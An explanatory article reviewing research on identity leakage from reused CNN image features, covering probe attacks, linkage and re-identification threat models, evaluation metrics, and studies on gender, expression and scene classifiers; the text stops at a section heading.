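# Identity leakage in transferable CNN features: why features trained for one task can reveal who a person is

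## Feature reuse and what identity leakage means

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a type of neural network that processes images. Before it gives an answer, such as "dog", "pneumonia" or "smiling", it turns each image into a list of numbers called features, which engineers often reuse for other purposes. Identity leakage means that someone could tell from these features whose image they came from, even though the network wasn't trained to recognise people. The size of this risk matters to hospitals and websites that store or share features instead of images.

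### From pixels to features

A computer stores a colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. The first layer of a CNN has a set of filters, each a small block of weights. A filter that covers, say, 5 by 5 pixels and 3 colours has 75 weights. The network places the filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. It then moves the filter one pixel at a time across the whole picture, repeating the calculation at each position. The results form a 28-by-28 grid called an activation map, with high values wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern. Each filter produces its own map, so a layer with six filters produces six maps.

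Most networks then set negative values to zero, and every few layers a pooling step shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 square. The next layer runs its own filters over the stacked maps. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) use this example in their Stanford lecture slides, *Image Classification with CNNs*. They note that first-layer filters often respond to edges and contrasting colours, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes and letters. They also say that CNNs dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020. Transformers, a different architecture, have since taken over, but they also turn an image into a list of numbers, so everything below applies to both.

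A CNN learns its filter weights through training, which starts from random weights. A loss function compares the network's answers with the correct labels and produces a number, the loss, that grows as the answers get worse. An algorithm then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, made the result visible. They trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet (1.3 million photos in 1,000 categories) and projected single activations back through the layers to find the pixels that had caused them. Layer 2 responded to corners, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects such as keyboards. They also slid a grey square across test pictures and recorded what changed. In one picture with several objects, the strongest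 feature map in layer 5 responded to the faces, while the network's classification depended on the dog. Detecting a face is very different from telling one face from another, but this was an early sign that features contain information not needed for the classification.

In that network, the last convolutional layer outputs 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. Two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, process these numbers, and a final layer converts the result into one probability per category. The network therefore splits naturally into two parts. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, write the model as M = C ∘ E: an encoder E turns the image x into features z = E(x), and a classifier C turns z into the prediction. Features can come from any layer, but they usually come from the encoder's last one. They are also commonly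 called a "feature vector" or "embedding".

### Why features outlive their first task

Training a good encoder takes many labelled pictures, which most people with an image problem do not have. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, found that features from an already trained network could often be used instead. They took OverFeat, a public network trained to classify objects, read out 4,096 numbers per picture from one of its layers, and trained only a linear classifier on them. The same features worked for recognising scenes, separating closely related categories and detecting attributes. For image retrieval, they compared pictures by the distance between their vectors, without a classifier. They concluded that such features should be the primary candidate for most visual recognition tasks.

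This is called transfer learning, and it is now standard practice. In a later edition of the Stanford course, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) tell students with little data to take a pretrained network, freeze its layers so their weights no longer change, and train only a new last layer for their own categories.

Image search uses the same vectors. A company computes one for every picture it holds, and a query returns the pictures with the nearest vectors. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), who work at the identity-verification company Persona, describe in *From Measurement to Mitigation* how online services use such searches to catch doctored documents and reused portraits. Many of these services cannot use face recognition because of privacy law or their own policies, so they use encoders that were not trained to identify people. If those encoders can match faces anyway, the services have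 the capability they meant to avoid.

Some organisations also share feature vectors to avoid sharing images. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, consider hospitals that might release features of brain scans for research without releasing the scans. Similarly, phones can run the first part of a network on the device and send only the features to a server, where an attacker may try to reconstruct the face from them.

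### Why identity can survive training

The basic reason for identity leakage is that the training loss measures only whether the answer was right. It rewards the encoder for keeping whatever the task needs, but has no term that penalizes keeping anything else.

A toy encoder with two output numbers makes this concrete. Suppose its task is to tell whether the person in a photo wears glasses. The first number, z₁, is high for glasses and low without. The second, z₂, tracks something about the shape of the face. Ana and Ben each supply two photos:

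| Photo | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, glasses | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Ana, no glasses | −1.9 | 1.1 |
| Ben, glasses | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Ben, no glasses | −2.2 | −0.9 |

The classifier computes a score w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b and converts it into a probability p of glasses. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and b = 0 it gets all four photos right. Under the standard cross-entropy loss L, with y = 1 for glasses and y = 0 for none, the pressure that training puts on the second number is

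∂L/∂z₂ = (p − y) · w₂,

which is zero when w₂ is zero. Training has no reason to shrink z₂ or to scramble it. Anyone who later obtains the vectors can ignore z₁, look at the sign of z₂, and separate Ana from Ben without a mistake.

The example also shows that a test can miss a leak if it compares vectors by the wrong rule. By plain distance, Ana with glasses is 1.9 from Ben with glasses and 4.0 from her own photo without them, so a nearest-neighbour search would match her to Ben. Her identity is still in the vector, but recovering it takes a rule that gives more weight to the second number.

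z₂ is present partly because the network never had to learn it. Even layers of random filters preserve much of the information in an image. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) created synthetic images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, then trained a single linear layer to recover each property from the features of frozen networks. It recovered all three well above chance from networks with random weights. In a second set of images, large letters were built out of small copies of other letters. Using features from an upper layer of an untrained network, a linear layer could identify both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing.

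Hermann and Lampinen also found, however, that training partly suppresses features the task does not need. After a network was trained on shape, for example, texture and colour were harder to recover than before training, though still recoverable above chance. The same weights feed many features, so adjusting them for the task probably disturbs the others. Nothing in the loss forces identity out of the features, but that does not establish how much remains. Hermann and Lampinen's results do not measure this either, because their images contained no faces.

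The choice of loss also affects how well features transfer. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained the same CNN on ImageNet with nine losses and then reused the frozen features on eight other datasets. Switching from standard softmax cross-entropy to a variant called cosine softmax raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.9%, but lowered accuracy at telling car models apart from 60.3% to 36.7%. The losses that improved ImageNet accuracy also pushed the pictures of each category closer together in feature space, erasing differences within a category that the later task needed. In the toy example, such a loss would push all photos with glasses towards one point, whether they show Ana or Ben.

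Kornblith and colleagues did not test for identity. But when a network sorts people by something other than identity, differences between individuals become variation within a category, and the same variation that makes features worth reusing seems likely to preserve identity too. Fully retraining the network on the new task removed most of the gap between loss functions, so the trade-off applies to frozen features, which are the ones people store and share.

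### What the attacker holds

Studies of identity leakage mostly assume the same attacker, and Bajar and colleagues state the assumptions formally. A data holder runs private scans through an encoder and releases only the vectors, or loses them in a breach. The attacker gets the vectors but not the scans or the names. The attacker can also run the same encoder, which is often a public download, on auxiliary data, meaning their own labelled images.

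Song and Shmatikov, who found that a gender classifier also recognises individuals, describe the attack in three steps. The attacker runs the encoder on every auxiliary image, trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the wanted label from the resulting features, and applies the probe to the leaked vector. In the toy case, the auxiliary data might be other photos of Ana and Ben, and the probe would learn the rule "positive z₂ means Ana". The attacker must be able to submit images and receive features, but doesn't need to see the encoder's weights. The auxiliary images can come from a different collection than the victim's. The attacker can also skip the probe and compare vectors directly, but this carries the risk shown in the toy example.

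How realistic the attack is depends mainly on whether the attacker can get auxiliary data. Named photos of faces are easy to find online, but brain scans are not, so Bajar and colleagues have to imagine a patient who visits two clinics and an attacker with access to the scans from one of them. The attack as described fails at its first step if the data holder keeps its encoder private and answers no queries.

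An attack can end in linkage or re-identification. In linkage, the attacker learns that two records belong to the same person, such as a vector released by clinic A and a scan from clinic B, but not who that person is. In re-identification, the attacker also learns the person's name. For example, if the scan from clinic B is filed under "Maria Lopez", the attacker can attach her name to the vector from clinic A. The matching step is the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the auxiliary record, here the scan, carries a name.

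### How researchers measure it

Researchers use two kinds of score, and they run them on two kinds of test population.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Deciding whether two vectors come from the same person | Two vectors have a similarity of 0.8, the threshold is 0.7, and the attacker declares a match |
| True match rate (TMR) | Share of same-person pairs that pass the threshold | 300 of 1,000 same-person pairs pass: 30% |
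| False match rate (FMR) | Share of different-person pairs that pass the same threshold | 10 of 100,000 different-person pairs pass: 0.01% |
| Rank-1 accuracy | How often the most similar record in a gallery belongs to the right person | For 90 of 100 query vectors, the nearest vector in the gallery is the same person's: 90% |
| Closed-set test | A test on people the probe was trained on | The probe trains on photos of 500 people and has to sort new photos of the same 500 |
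| Open-set test | A test on people the probe has never seen | The probe trains on 400 people and has to match photos of 100 others |

A TMR is only informative alongside its FMR, because a low enough threshold accepts every pair. An attacker searching a large collection needs a very small FMR. Against a million strangers, an FMR of 1% produces 10,000 false matches per query, an FMR of 0.01% produces 100, and an FMR of one in a million produces one. George and colleagues report that operators of face recognition aim for an FMR between one in 10,000 and one in a million. In their own tests, George and colleagues choose the threshold on one group of people and keep it fixed when measuring a different group, because choosing it on the test group would make the results look better than they are.

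Rank-1 accuracy has no threshold for accepting a match. The attacker always takes the nearest record, even when the victim is not in the gallery, so the figure describes an attack in which the victim is known to be there. It also depends on the size of the gallery. With one record per person, a random guess is right 1 time in 10 among ten people and 1 time in 10,000 among ten thousand, so 90% accuracy would be a far stronger result with the larger gallery.

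Closed-set results are easier to get, but they are weaker evidence that the features separate people in general. A probe that sorts photos of 500 known people may have learned quirks of those 500. Success on people outside the probe's training data means that the features do generalize, and an attacker needs such features to link those people's records. A closed-set leak can still do harm, because an attacker looking for a few hundred particular people can train the probe on them.

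None of these figures alone shows which parts of an image the match depends on. If all photos of a person come from one afternoon, the match may come from the same shirt and wallpaper, or in medical images from the same scanner. An attacker can also exploit a shirt, but only in photos where the person wears the same one. George and colleagues therefore also cover an area of the face or an equal area of the background, and compare how far the similarity of a pair drops in each case.

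### Three things that are easily confused with it

A separate question is whether a person's pictures were in the training data. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test for this in CLIP, called the identity inference attack. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned web pictures to bring each picture's vector close to its caption's vector. The tester needs some photos of a person, the person's name, and the ability to query the model. They submit each photo with a long list of captions that differ only in the name, and note which name the model ranks highest. They repeat this with several caption wordings and, for each wording, take the majority name across the photos. If the right name wins for enough wordings, they conclude that the person was in the training data. The attack worked on a CLIP model whose training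 set of 2.8 million pairs contained each target person only 75 times. Ordinary membership inference tests only whether one particular picture was in the training set.

Identity leakage can affect people whose photos were not in the encoder's training data. If someone's first photo was taken after the encoder was trained, an attacker can still link two leaked vectors from their photos, because the link depends on how the encoder processes faces in general. The name-guessing attack needs a text encoder that has learned names, and a plain CNN has no text encoder.

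The second case is inferring attributes. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Popular Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks Implicitly Learn...* reports that probes can read age, gender and race with very high accuracy from three widely used CNNs, even with few labelled examples. As with identity, the attacker uses a probe on frozen features, but learns a fact about the person without matching them to another record. A vector can reveal several attributes and still not identify anyone. Knowing someone's sex rules out about half of humanity, and it would take about 33 independent yes-or-no facts, each halving the remaining candidates, to single out one person among eight billion.

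The third case is the reverse, in which features trained to identify people reveal other things about the picture. Face-recognition models such as ArcFace are encoders trained to tell people apart. Their loss pulls vectors of the same person together whatever the pose, light or expression, so the vectors ought not to carry information about those things. Li, Smith and Huber (2023), in *ID2image*, tested this by training small probes on the vectors of two such models, VGGFace2 and ArcFace. The probes could tell whether the person was smiling 91.0% of the time from VGGFace2 vectors and 81.7% of the time from ArcFace vectors. Always giving the more common answer would be right 50.4% of the time. The probes also recovered the positions of facial landmarks, and with them the pose, more accurately than assuming an average face would. But the probe for hats on ArcFace vectors scored 96.7%, the same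 as always answering "no hat", and the estimates of the picture's colours, a rough stand-in for lighting and background, were only modestly better than assuming the average.

The pattern resembles what Hermann and Lampinen saw with shapes and colours. *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (2019) follows two face-recognition networks through training and finds that information about identity rises while information about head angle, sex and age falls. Some of that other information remains, and part of it is probably useful to the task. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, found that the vectors of two such models separate clearly into men and women, although the loss contains only identity labels. Sex rarely changes between two photos of one person, so it helps to tell people apart. Information about smiling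 also survives in these vectors, which is more surprising because a person may smile in one photo and not in another.

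## A gender classifier that also recognises individuals

Song and Shmatikov use "overlearning" to mean that a network trained on a simple task also learns to recognise sensitive attributes outside that task. They present their 2020 study as the first systematic account. The only earlier mention they found was an anecdotal remark in another paper's acknowledgments. Their main example is a network trained to tell men from women, whose features can also be used to identify the person in the picture.

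### The FaceScrub experiment

Song and Shmatikov downloaded 74,000 photos of 500 people from FaceScrub, a public collection of face images, and shrank each to 50 by 50 pixels. Their CNN, small even for 2019, had three convolutional layers with 16, 32 and 64 filters, then two fully connected layers, the last of which outputs 64 numbers. They trained it on 80% of the photos to predict gender. On the remaining 20%, it was right 98.77% of the time, compared with 53.53% for always guessing the more common gender.

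They then trained a probe to name the person from those 64 numbers, using about 29,600 photos, or 59 per person. It picked the right name out of 500 for 33.65% of the test photos. Always naming the person with the most photos would have scored 1.42%.

Gender accounts for a little of this, because knowing that a photo shows a woman rules out all the men. An attacker who knew only the gender would do best by always naming the most photographed person of that gender. The most photographed man and woman can each appear in at most 1.42% of the photos, so this attacker would be right at most 2.84% of the time. The probe was right about 12 times as often. The classifier's confidence might also help a little, if it is consistently lower for some faces than others, but one number is unlikely to distinguish hundreds of people.

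Song and Shmatikov also say that the attributes they study are neither correlated with the task label nor finer versions of it. This seems to be wrong for identity. If each person has the same gender label in all their photos, identity determines gender, and the 500 names are a finer division of the two gender classes. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, should then be 1, but they report 0.044. The 2.84% limit doesn't depend on this figure, but the relationship between identity and gender matters for explaining the leak, because earlier work, which they cite, had already found that CNNs trained on broad classes can also tell apart the narrower classes inside them.

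The test is closed-set, since the encoder and the probe were both trained on the same 500 people who appear in the test photos. The result therefore doesn't show that the features would distinguish between two people who weren't in the training data.

The nearest thing to an open-set follow-up is Marshalkin's *Position* (2026), which tested 14 models, including age estimators and models of other facial attributes, on three standard sets of face pairs. The main test compared the vectors of each pair directly. Even at an FMR of 1%, a hundred times looser than US federal identity checks require, the age estimators could not meaningfully match faces at any layer. Direct comparison can miss a leak, as the glasses example showed, so Marshalkin also trained a probe on the frozen features using a large face-recognition dataset. Performance was still poor on the harder pairs, which combine photos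 taken 30 years apart or a frontal view with a profile. Marshalkin works for Sumsub, which develops one of the tested age estimators, and estimating age is a different task from classifying gender. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that the FaceScrub leak would extend to people the network has never seen.

### Turning the classifier into a face recogniser

Someone who has the network itself, not just its features, can also retrain it. Song and Shmatikov kept the gender classifier's convolutional layers, replaced the fully connected layers with new random ones, and fine-tuned the result to recognise the 500 people. They used only 2 to 10% of the data, or roughly 2 to 15 photos per person. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network from scratch on the same photos.

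The repurposed network was always better at identifying people, by 7.0 percentage points with 2% of the data, 15.1 with 4%, 7.0 with 6%, 11.8 with 8% and 9.4 with 10%. The gains vary without any trend, so the individual figures are probably noisy. Song and Shmatikov report only the differences, so it is unclear how well an attacker's network would recognise faces.

This is weaker evidence of what the gender classifier had learned than the probe is, because fine-tuning changes the network. Filters for edges and textures are useful for almost any image task, so a network trained on cars or furniture might have given a similar advantage, but there was no such comparison. The source of the advantage wouldn't matter to an attacker, but it matters for the claim that learning gender involves learning identity.

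### Race, and attempts to repeat the result

Song and Shmatikov ran a similar test on UTKFace, a set of over 23,000 faces labelled with age, gender and race. From a gender classifier's features, a probe inferred race correctly 62.18% of the time, compared with 42.52% for guessing. They then trained four more gender classifiers, each on faces of one race, and tested them on White, Black, Asian and Indian faces. The probes still inferred race correctly between 60.81% and 61.99% of the time.

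A network trained only on White faces can't have learned from its training data how they differ from Black or Asian faces. Song and Shmatikov take the result as a sign that the classifiers learn general features. A simpler explanation may be that skin colour is visible in the raw pixels. Hermann and Lampinen could read an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of a network with random weights. If race survives in the same way, the choice of training faces should make little difference, which matches the probe results.

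Later studies of attributes gave mixed results. He and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning*, trained ResNet-18, a much deeper CNN, to predict gender on UTKFace. A probe for race on its features scored 42.2%, when guessing would have scored 42.1%. They also trained the same architecture with contrastive learning, which needs no labels and teaches the encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one picture and dissimilar vectors to different pictures. The race probe scored 70.1% on this encoder's features. The two encoders were about equally good for predicting gender (87.5% and 85.8%), so a network can evidently predict gender whether or not its features reveal race to a simple probe.

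*ML-Doctor* (2021) swapped the roles, with race as the task and gender as the attribute to infer. With ResNet-18, the probe was about 80% accurate, compared with a little over 50% for guessing. The study also found no clear relationship between this kind of leak and overfitting, which suggests that memorisation of the training photos is not the cause. Neither study tested for identity, so only the original experiment supports the 33.65% figure.

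### Comparing the layers of two networks

To find where in the network the leak arises, Song and Shmatikov trained a second network to recognise the 500 people and compared it with the gender classifier layer by layer. They used linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between pictures in one network match those in the other. Comparing the outputs one by one would be meaningless, because the tenth number in one network has no particular counterpart in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to neural network research.

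The calculation starts by running the same pictures through both networks. The outputs of one layer of the first network go into a matrix X, with one row per picture and one column per output number. Those of the second network go into a matrix Y. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is large when columns of X rise and fall together with columns of Y. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Rotating all the vectors of one network, or multiplying them by a constant, leaves the score unchanged.

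Song and Shmatikov compared the gender and identity networks and found that their lower layers became very similar early in training. On FaceScrub, the upper layers were similar too. They read this as evidence that training on either task produces the same general features.

Later work on CKA makes the lower-layer result much less informative. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two scrambled copies of a trained network by adding random noise to its weights. The first layers of the two copies had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. Images with similar pixels remain similar after one layer, almost regardless of the weights. When Cui and colleagues corrected for this, the scores fell to 0.43 for the scrambled copies and 0.72 for the trained and fine-tuned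 networks.

Layer width also affects the estimated CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of pictures, widening the layers pushes the estimate towards 1 whatever the true similarity. The convolutional layers in the FaceScrub networks output thousands of numbers per picture, and the last layer outputs 64. The same paper describes a correction that removes this inflation, but Song and Shmatikov made their comparison years earlier, without it. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026) show in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator.

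The similarity of the upper layers is harder to dismiss, but it has two possible explanations: the gender network may encode identity, or the identity network may encode gender. CKA is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish between them, and Leroy and colleagues found that face-recognition models do separate men from women. Using a related measure on their synthetic images, Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained on different tasks resembled an untrained network more than they resembled each other. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that different tasks generally lead to the same features.

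A CKA score is also a poor guide to what a probe can recover. In the glasses example, if we round the first number to ±2 and the second to ±1, and compare that encoder with one that outputs only the second number, which separates Ana from Ben, the numerator is 16, the denominator is √272 · 4 ≈ 66, and CKA is 0.24. The score is low because the glasses number varies more and dominates it, but a probe on the first encoder would still tell Ana from Ben every time.

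### Does learning gender create the leak?

Song and Shmatikov conjecture that varied training data is one of the causes. They draw on theoretical work suggesting that networks learn simple solutions when each class contains few kinds of example, and more complex ones when it contains many. On this view, a network that must sort 500 faces into two groups develops features general enough to use for other tasks, including recognising the faces.

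As a test, they trained one gender classifier on 50 people and another on 500, with the same total number of photos, and used CKA to compare each trained network with its own random starting state. The network trained on 50 people stayed closer to its starting state. This fits the conjecture, but they don't report how well a probe could identify people from either network. A network can move away from its random weights without gaining information about identity, and Hermann and Lampinen's networks lost information about irrelevant properties as they trained. The smaller group also had ten times as many photos per person, which may simply have made the task easier. *ML-Doctor* reports no strong effect of dataset complexity on attribute leaks, but it compared only two face datasets, with different attributes to infer.

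The FaceScrub results also lack a more basic control, which is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network or on the raw pixels. Without it, they can't show how much of the leak comes from gender training. If the probe identified people 30% of the time from random filters, training would have added almost nothing, whereas 5% would mean that training created most of the leak.

Experiments on photos of animals and vehicles suggest how training treats distinctions inside a class. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, into five pairs, such as cats with ships. Late in training, the vectors of each pair shrank into what looked like a single cluster. But each cluster still had two parts, and by separating them Yang and colleagues could recover the ten original categories with 93% accuracy on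 test photos. The two parts were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, got nearly the opposite result with the same dataset and architecture. They trained the network to sort the ten categories into two arbitrary groups. Information about the original category rose and then, around the hundredth pass, fell until a small decoder could extract no more than the group label provides. The drop occurred only with small batches and high learning rates. With a low learning rate, the network kept the information.

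The results may disagree because Yang and colleagues used a clustering method that magnifies small differences, which an ordinary decoder might miss. If so, He and Zhang's failure to find race doesn't prove that the information was gone. Song and Shmatikov trained their gender classifier for only 30 passes, so training may also have ended before the network discarded details it didn't need, although *ML-Doctor* found that attribute leaks hardly changed with longer training. Merged categories are also an imperfect stand-in for gender, because a network can hardly group cats with ships without learning to recognise both, but it can tell men from women without recognising individuals.

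Song and Shmatikov go further and suggest that overlearning may be "intrinsic" to some tasks. They cite their failed attempts to train sensitive attributes out of the features, and conclude that regulators should control how models are used rather than what they learn. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, object that the "intrinsic" claim rests on too few observations, and prove a more precise version. They separate out fundamental leakage, which is what the task label alone reveals. In FaceScrub, a guess at identity based only on that label is right at most 2.84% of the time.

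Their theorem covers what the features leak beyond the label. It assumes that no picture's label is certain, which is plausible for labels such as "smiling" or "attractive". If the features make an attacker better than guessing at the task by some factor, they also make the attacker better at inferring at least one attribute, by at least the same factor, than knowing only the label would. For the FaceScrub classifier, the factor for the task was 98.77/53.53, or about 1.8. The gain for identity was at least 33.65/2.84, or about 12.

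So even if the theorem applies to gender labels, it guarantees a much smaller leak than the one Song and Shmatikov measured, and the leaked attribute need not be identity. Stadler and colleagues show that if the picture does determine the label with certainty, an encoder with no extra leakage exists. It can output just the label, but then nobody could reuse its features for other tasks.

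## Networks trained on expressions, objects and scenes

A person's expression, unlike their gender label, changes from photo to photo. If a set of photos shows every person with every expression, knowing that someone is smiling doesn't help identify them. Ignoring identity can even help an expression classifier, since it must give the same answer for thousands of different smiling people. If its features still reveal who someone is, the expression labels can't explain why.

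### Reading identity from an expression classifier

On the classical view in neuroscience, one brain pathway works out whose face it is and another works out what the face expresses, and each discards the information the other needs. In *Challenging the Classical View*, Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023) tested whether an artificial network would do the same.

The expression network was a small DenseNet, a CNN in which each layer of a block also receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. It had one convolutional layer, three blocks of three layers each, and a final linear layer. Its training set, FER2013, consists of 28,709 greyscale face photos of 48 by 48 pixels, each labelled with one of seven expressions. The network classified 63.5% of new photos correctly, compared with 14% for guessing and about 65% for human viewers.

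They then froze the network and switched to KDEF, a set of laboratory photographs in which 70 people each show the same seven expressions from several angles. They trained a linear probe to identify the person from two of three views (the frontal view and the two at 45 degrees), tested it on the third, and averaged the results over the three choices of test view. Turning the head changes the position of every part of the face, so a probe trained directly on the pixels did badly, scoring 6.3% compared with 1.4% for guessing.

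For comparison, they gave the same architecture three other treatments. One version learned to recognise 1,503 people from 28,709 photos in CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. Another learned to sort 1,890 aerial photographs into 21 types of land use, which it did with 81% accuracy. The third kept its random starting weights. They repeated everything with ten networks of each kind. The probe named the right person this often:

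| Features taken from | Trained on identity | Trained on scenes | Trained on expressions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Block 1 | 11.9% | 7.8% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Block 2 | 22.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| Block 3 | 53.8% | 29.6% | 20.2% | 6.1% |

The probe identified the person correctly 20.2% of the time using features from the last block of the expression network, about 14 times as often as guessing. This is still a closed-set test, but the encoder had learned from a separate collection of faces, unlike in the FaceScrub experiment.

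The untrained network is a control, which the FaceScrub experiment lacked, and it shows how much training adds to the results in the other columns. At block 2, random weights give 13.6%, and training on expressions adds barely a point. Training makes a large difference only in the last block, where it raises the result from 6.1% to 20.2%. An attacker who could pick the best layer of either network would therefore gain about 7 points from training, rather than the 14 points seen in the last block.

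The untrained result also distinguishes detecting faces from identifying people. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found that AlexNet, an eight-layer CNN, contains units that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects even when all its weights are random. Those units were good enough to detect faces, but the last block of Schwartz and colleagues' untrained network was no better than raw pixels for identifying people.

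### Why accuracy rises through the layers

Schwartz and colleagues emphasise that identity became easier to read in later layers, although the task didn't require it. In the expression network, though, accuracy first drops to the level of raw pixels in block 1 and then climbs.

The share of identity information that a linear probe can use rises in later layers, but the total amount can't, because each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output. A linear probe works poorly on raw pixels because its weights are fixed, and a weight that falls on the nose in one view falls on the cheek in another.

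All possible photos of one person can be pictured as points that form a surface in the space of pixel values. The surfaces of different people are curved and tangled together, but a linear probe can only separate them with flat boundaries. A trained network gradually straightens the surfaces out. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that when a network untangles expressions, it partly untangles people too, as pulling on two ends of a piece of yarn can loosen the whole knot.

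Pooling after the first and second blocks might explain some of the improvement. It makes later features depend less on exactly where something appears in the picture, which should help with turned heads. But the untrained network pools in the same way, and its accuracy fell in the last block.

### Identity and expression in different directions

An expression network could end up with usable information about identity in two ways. Recognizing expressions and recognizing people might rely on the same features, such as the shape of the mouth. Or the network might need to separate the effects of expression and identity on how a face looks. For example, a person whose mouth naturally turns down can look sad when they aren't, and a network could avoid this error if it also represented the permanent shape of the face. It would then represent both identity and expression, but in different features.

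To tell these apart, Schwartz and colleagues measured the angles between them. For each layer, they averaged a person's feature vectors over all expressions, which gave one vector per person, and used principal component analysis to find the five directions along which these averages varied most. They did the same for expressions, averaging over people. The congruence coefficient combines the angles θᵢⱼ between each of the five identity directions and each of the five expression directions:

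C = Σᵢ Σⱼ cos² θᵢⱼ.

It is 0 if every identity direction is at right angles to every expression direction, and 5 if the two sets span the same space.

A case with two output numbers and one direction of each kind shows why the angle matters to a probe:

| | Neutral | Smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Ben | (1, 0) | (1.8, 0.6) |

Averaged over expressions, Ben differs from Ana by (1, 0), the identity direction. Averaged over people, smiling differs from neutral by (0.8, 0.6), the expression direction. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so C is 0.64. The first number alone doesn't identify people reliably, because Ana's smile moves her from 0 to 0.8, closer to a neutral Ben than to her own neutral photo. A linear probe can correct for this with weights of 0.6 and −0.8, which give Ana a score of 0 and Ben a score of 0.6 whether or not they smile. But this correction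 shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.6, so the same amount of noise causes more mistakes. If a smile added (0, 1) instead, C would be 0 and the probe could use the full gap.

In both the expression network and the identity network, congruence was highest in the first layer and fell from layer to layer. Identity was easiest to read in the layers where it shared the least with expression. This counts against the idea that the two tasks simply use the same features, but some congruence remained, so Schwartz and colleagues can't rule out partial overlap.

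It is less certain that the networks actively separate identity from expression. Two sets of five directions drawn at random in a space of n dimensions have an expected congruence of 25/n, or 0.25 for a layer with 100 outputs, so a low value may mean only that the directions are unrelated. Schwartz and colleagues calculated the coefficient for their three trained networks but not for the untrained one, which would have provided a baseline. Low congruence does make it more plausible that someone could remove identity from expression features without ruining them.

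### The scene network as a test

Schwartz and colleagues hypothesise that recognising expressions and recognising people are complementary tasks, and that a network gets better at one by also representing the other. A more mundane alternative explanation is that any well-trained visual features can be used to tell faces apart to some extent.

The two explanations predict different results for the scene network. It was trained without faces, so it had no expressions to separate from identity. If the complementary-task hypothesis explains the leak, the scene network's features should reveal less about identity than the expression network's. They revealed more (29.6% compared with 20.2%). Schwartz and colleagues report this result and say they don't know why a scene classifier does so well, but they leave the scene network out of their abstract.

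The congruence results support the same conclusion. Congruence also fell through the layers of the scene network, but it stayed higher than in the two networks trained on faces. Schwartz and colleagues had predicted this because they expected only training on faces to separate identity from expression. But the scene network, despite its less separated directions, revealed more about identity than the expression network did, so this kind of separation can't be the main thing that makes people identifiable.

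The results support Schwartz and colleagues' hypothesis better in the opposite direction, from identity to expression. The probe named the expression correctly 44.4% of the time with features from the identity network, 33.0% with those from the scene network and 16.5% with those from the untrained one. Learning to recognise people therefore helped with expressions more than learning to recognise land use did. This might be because the tasks are complementary, or because telling people apart requires fine detail around the eyes and mouth. The researchers blur this difference in their discussion when they say that transfer from scenes to faces was similar to transfer between the two face tasks. Identity leakage concerns transfer from expression to identity, and the hypothesis isn't needed to explain that.

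The mundane explanation, that any well-trained features can reveal identity, fits better, but results for such features ranged from 20% to 54% in the same architecture. The expression network was nearly as accurate as people at its own task and still came last among the trained networks. One possible reason is that its training suppressed information about identity, much as Hermann and Lampinen's networks partly lost features that their task didn't need. Training on aerial photographs does not suppress differences between faces, because the photographs contain no faces. The scene network also revealed identity with a fifteenth as many training pictures, which is some evidence against Song and Shmatikov's conjecture that varied training data causes the leak. However, these results come from one small architecture and 70 people in a laboratory, and the training sets differ in too many ways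 to isolate a cause.

### Object classifiers and a thousand faces

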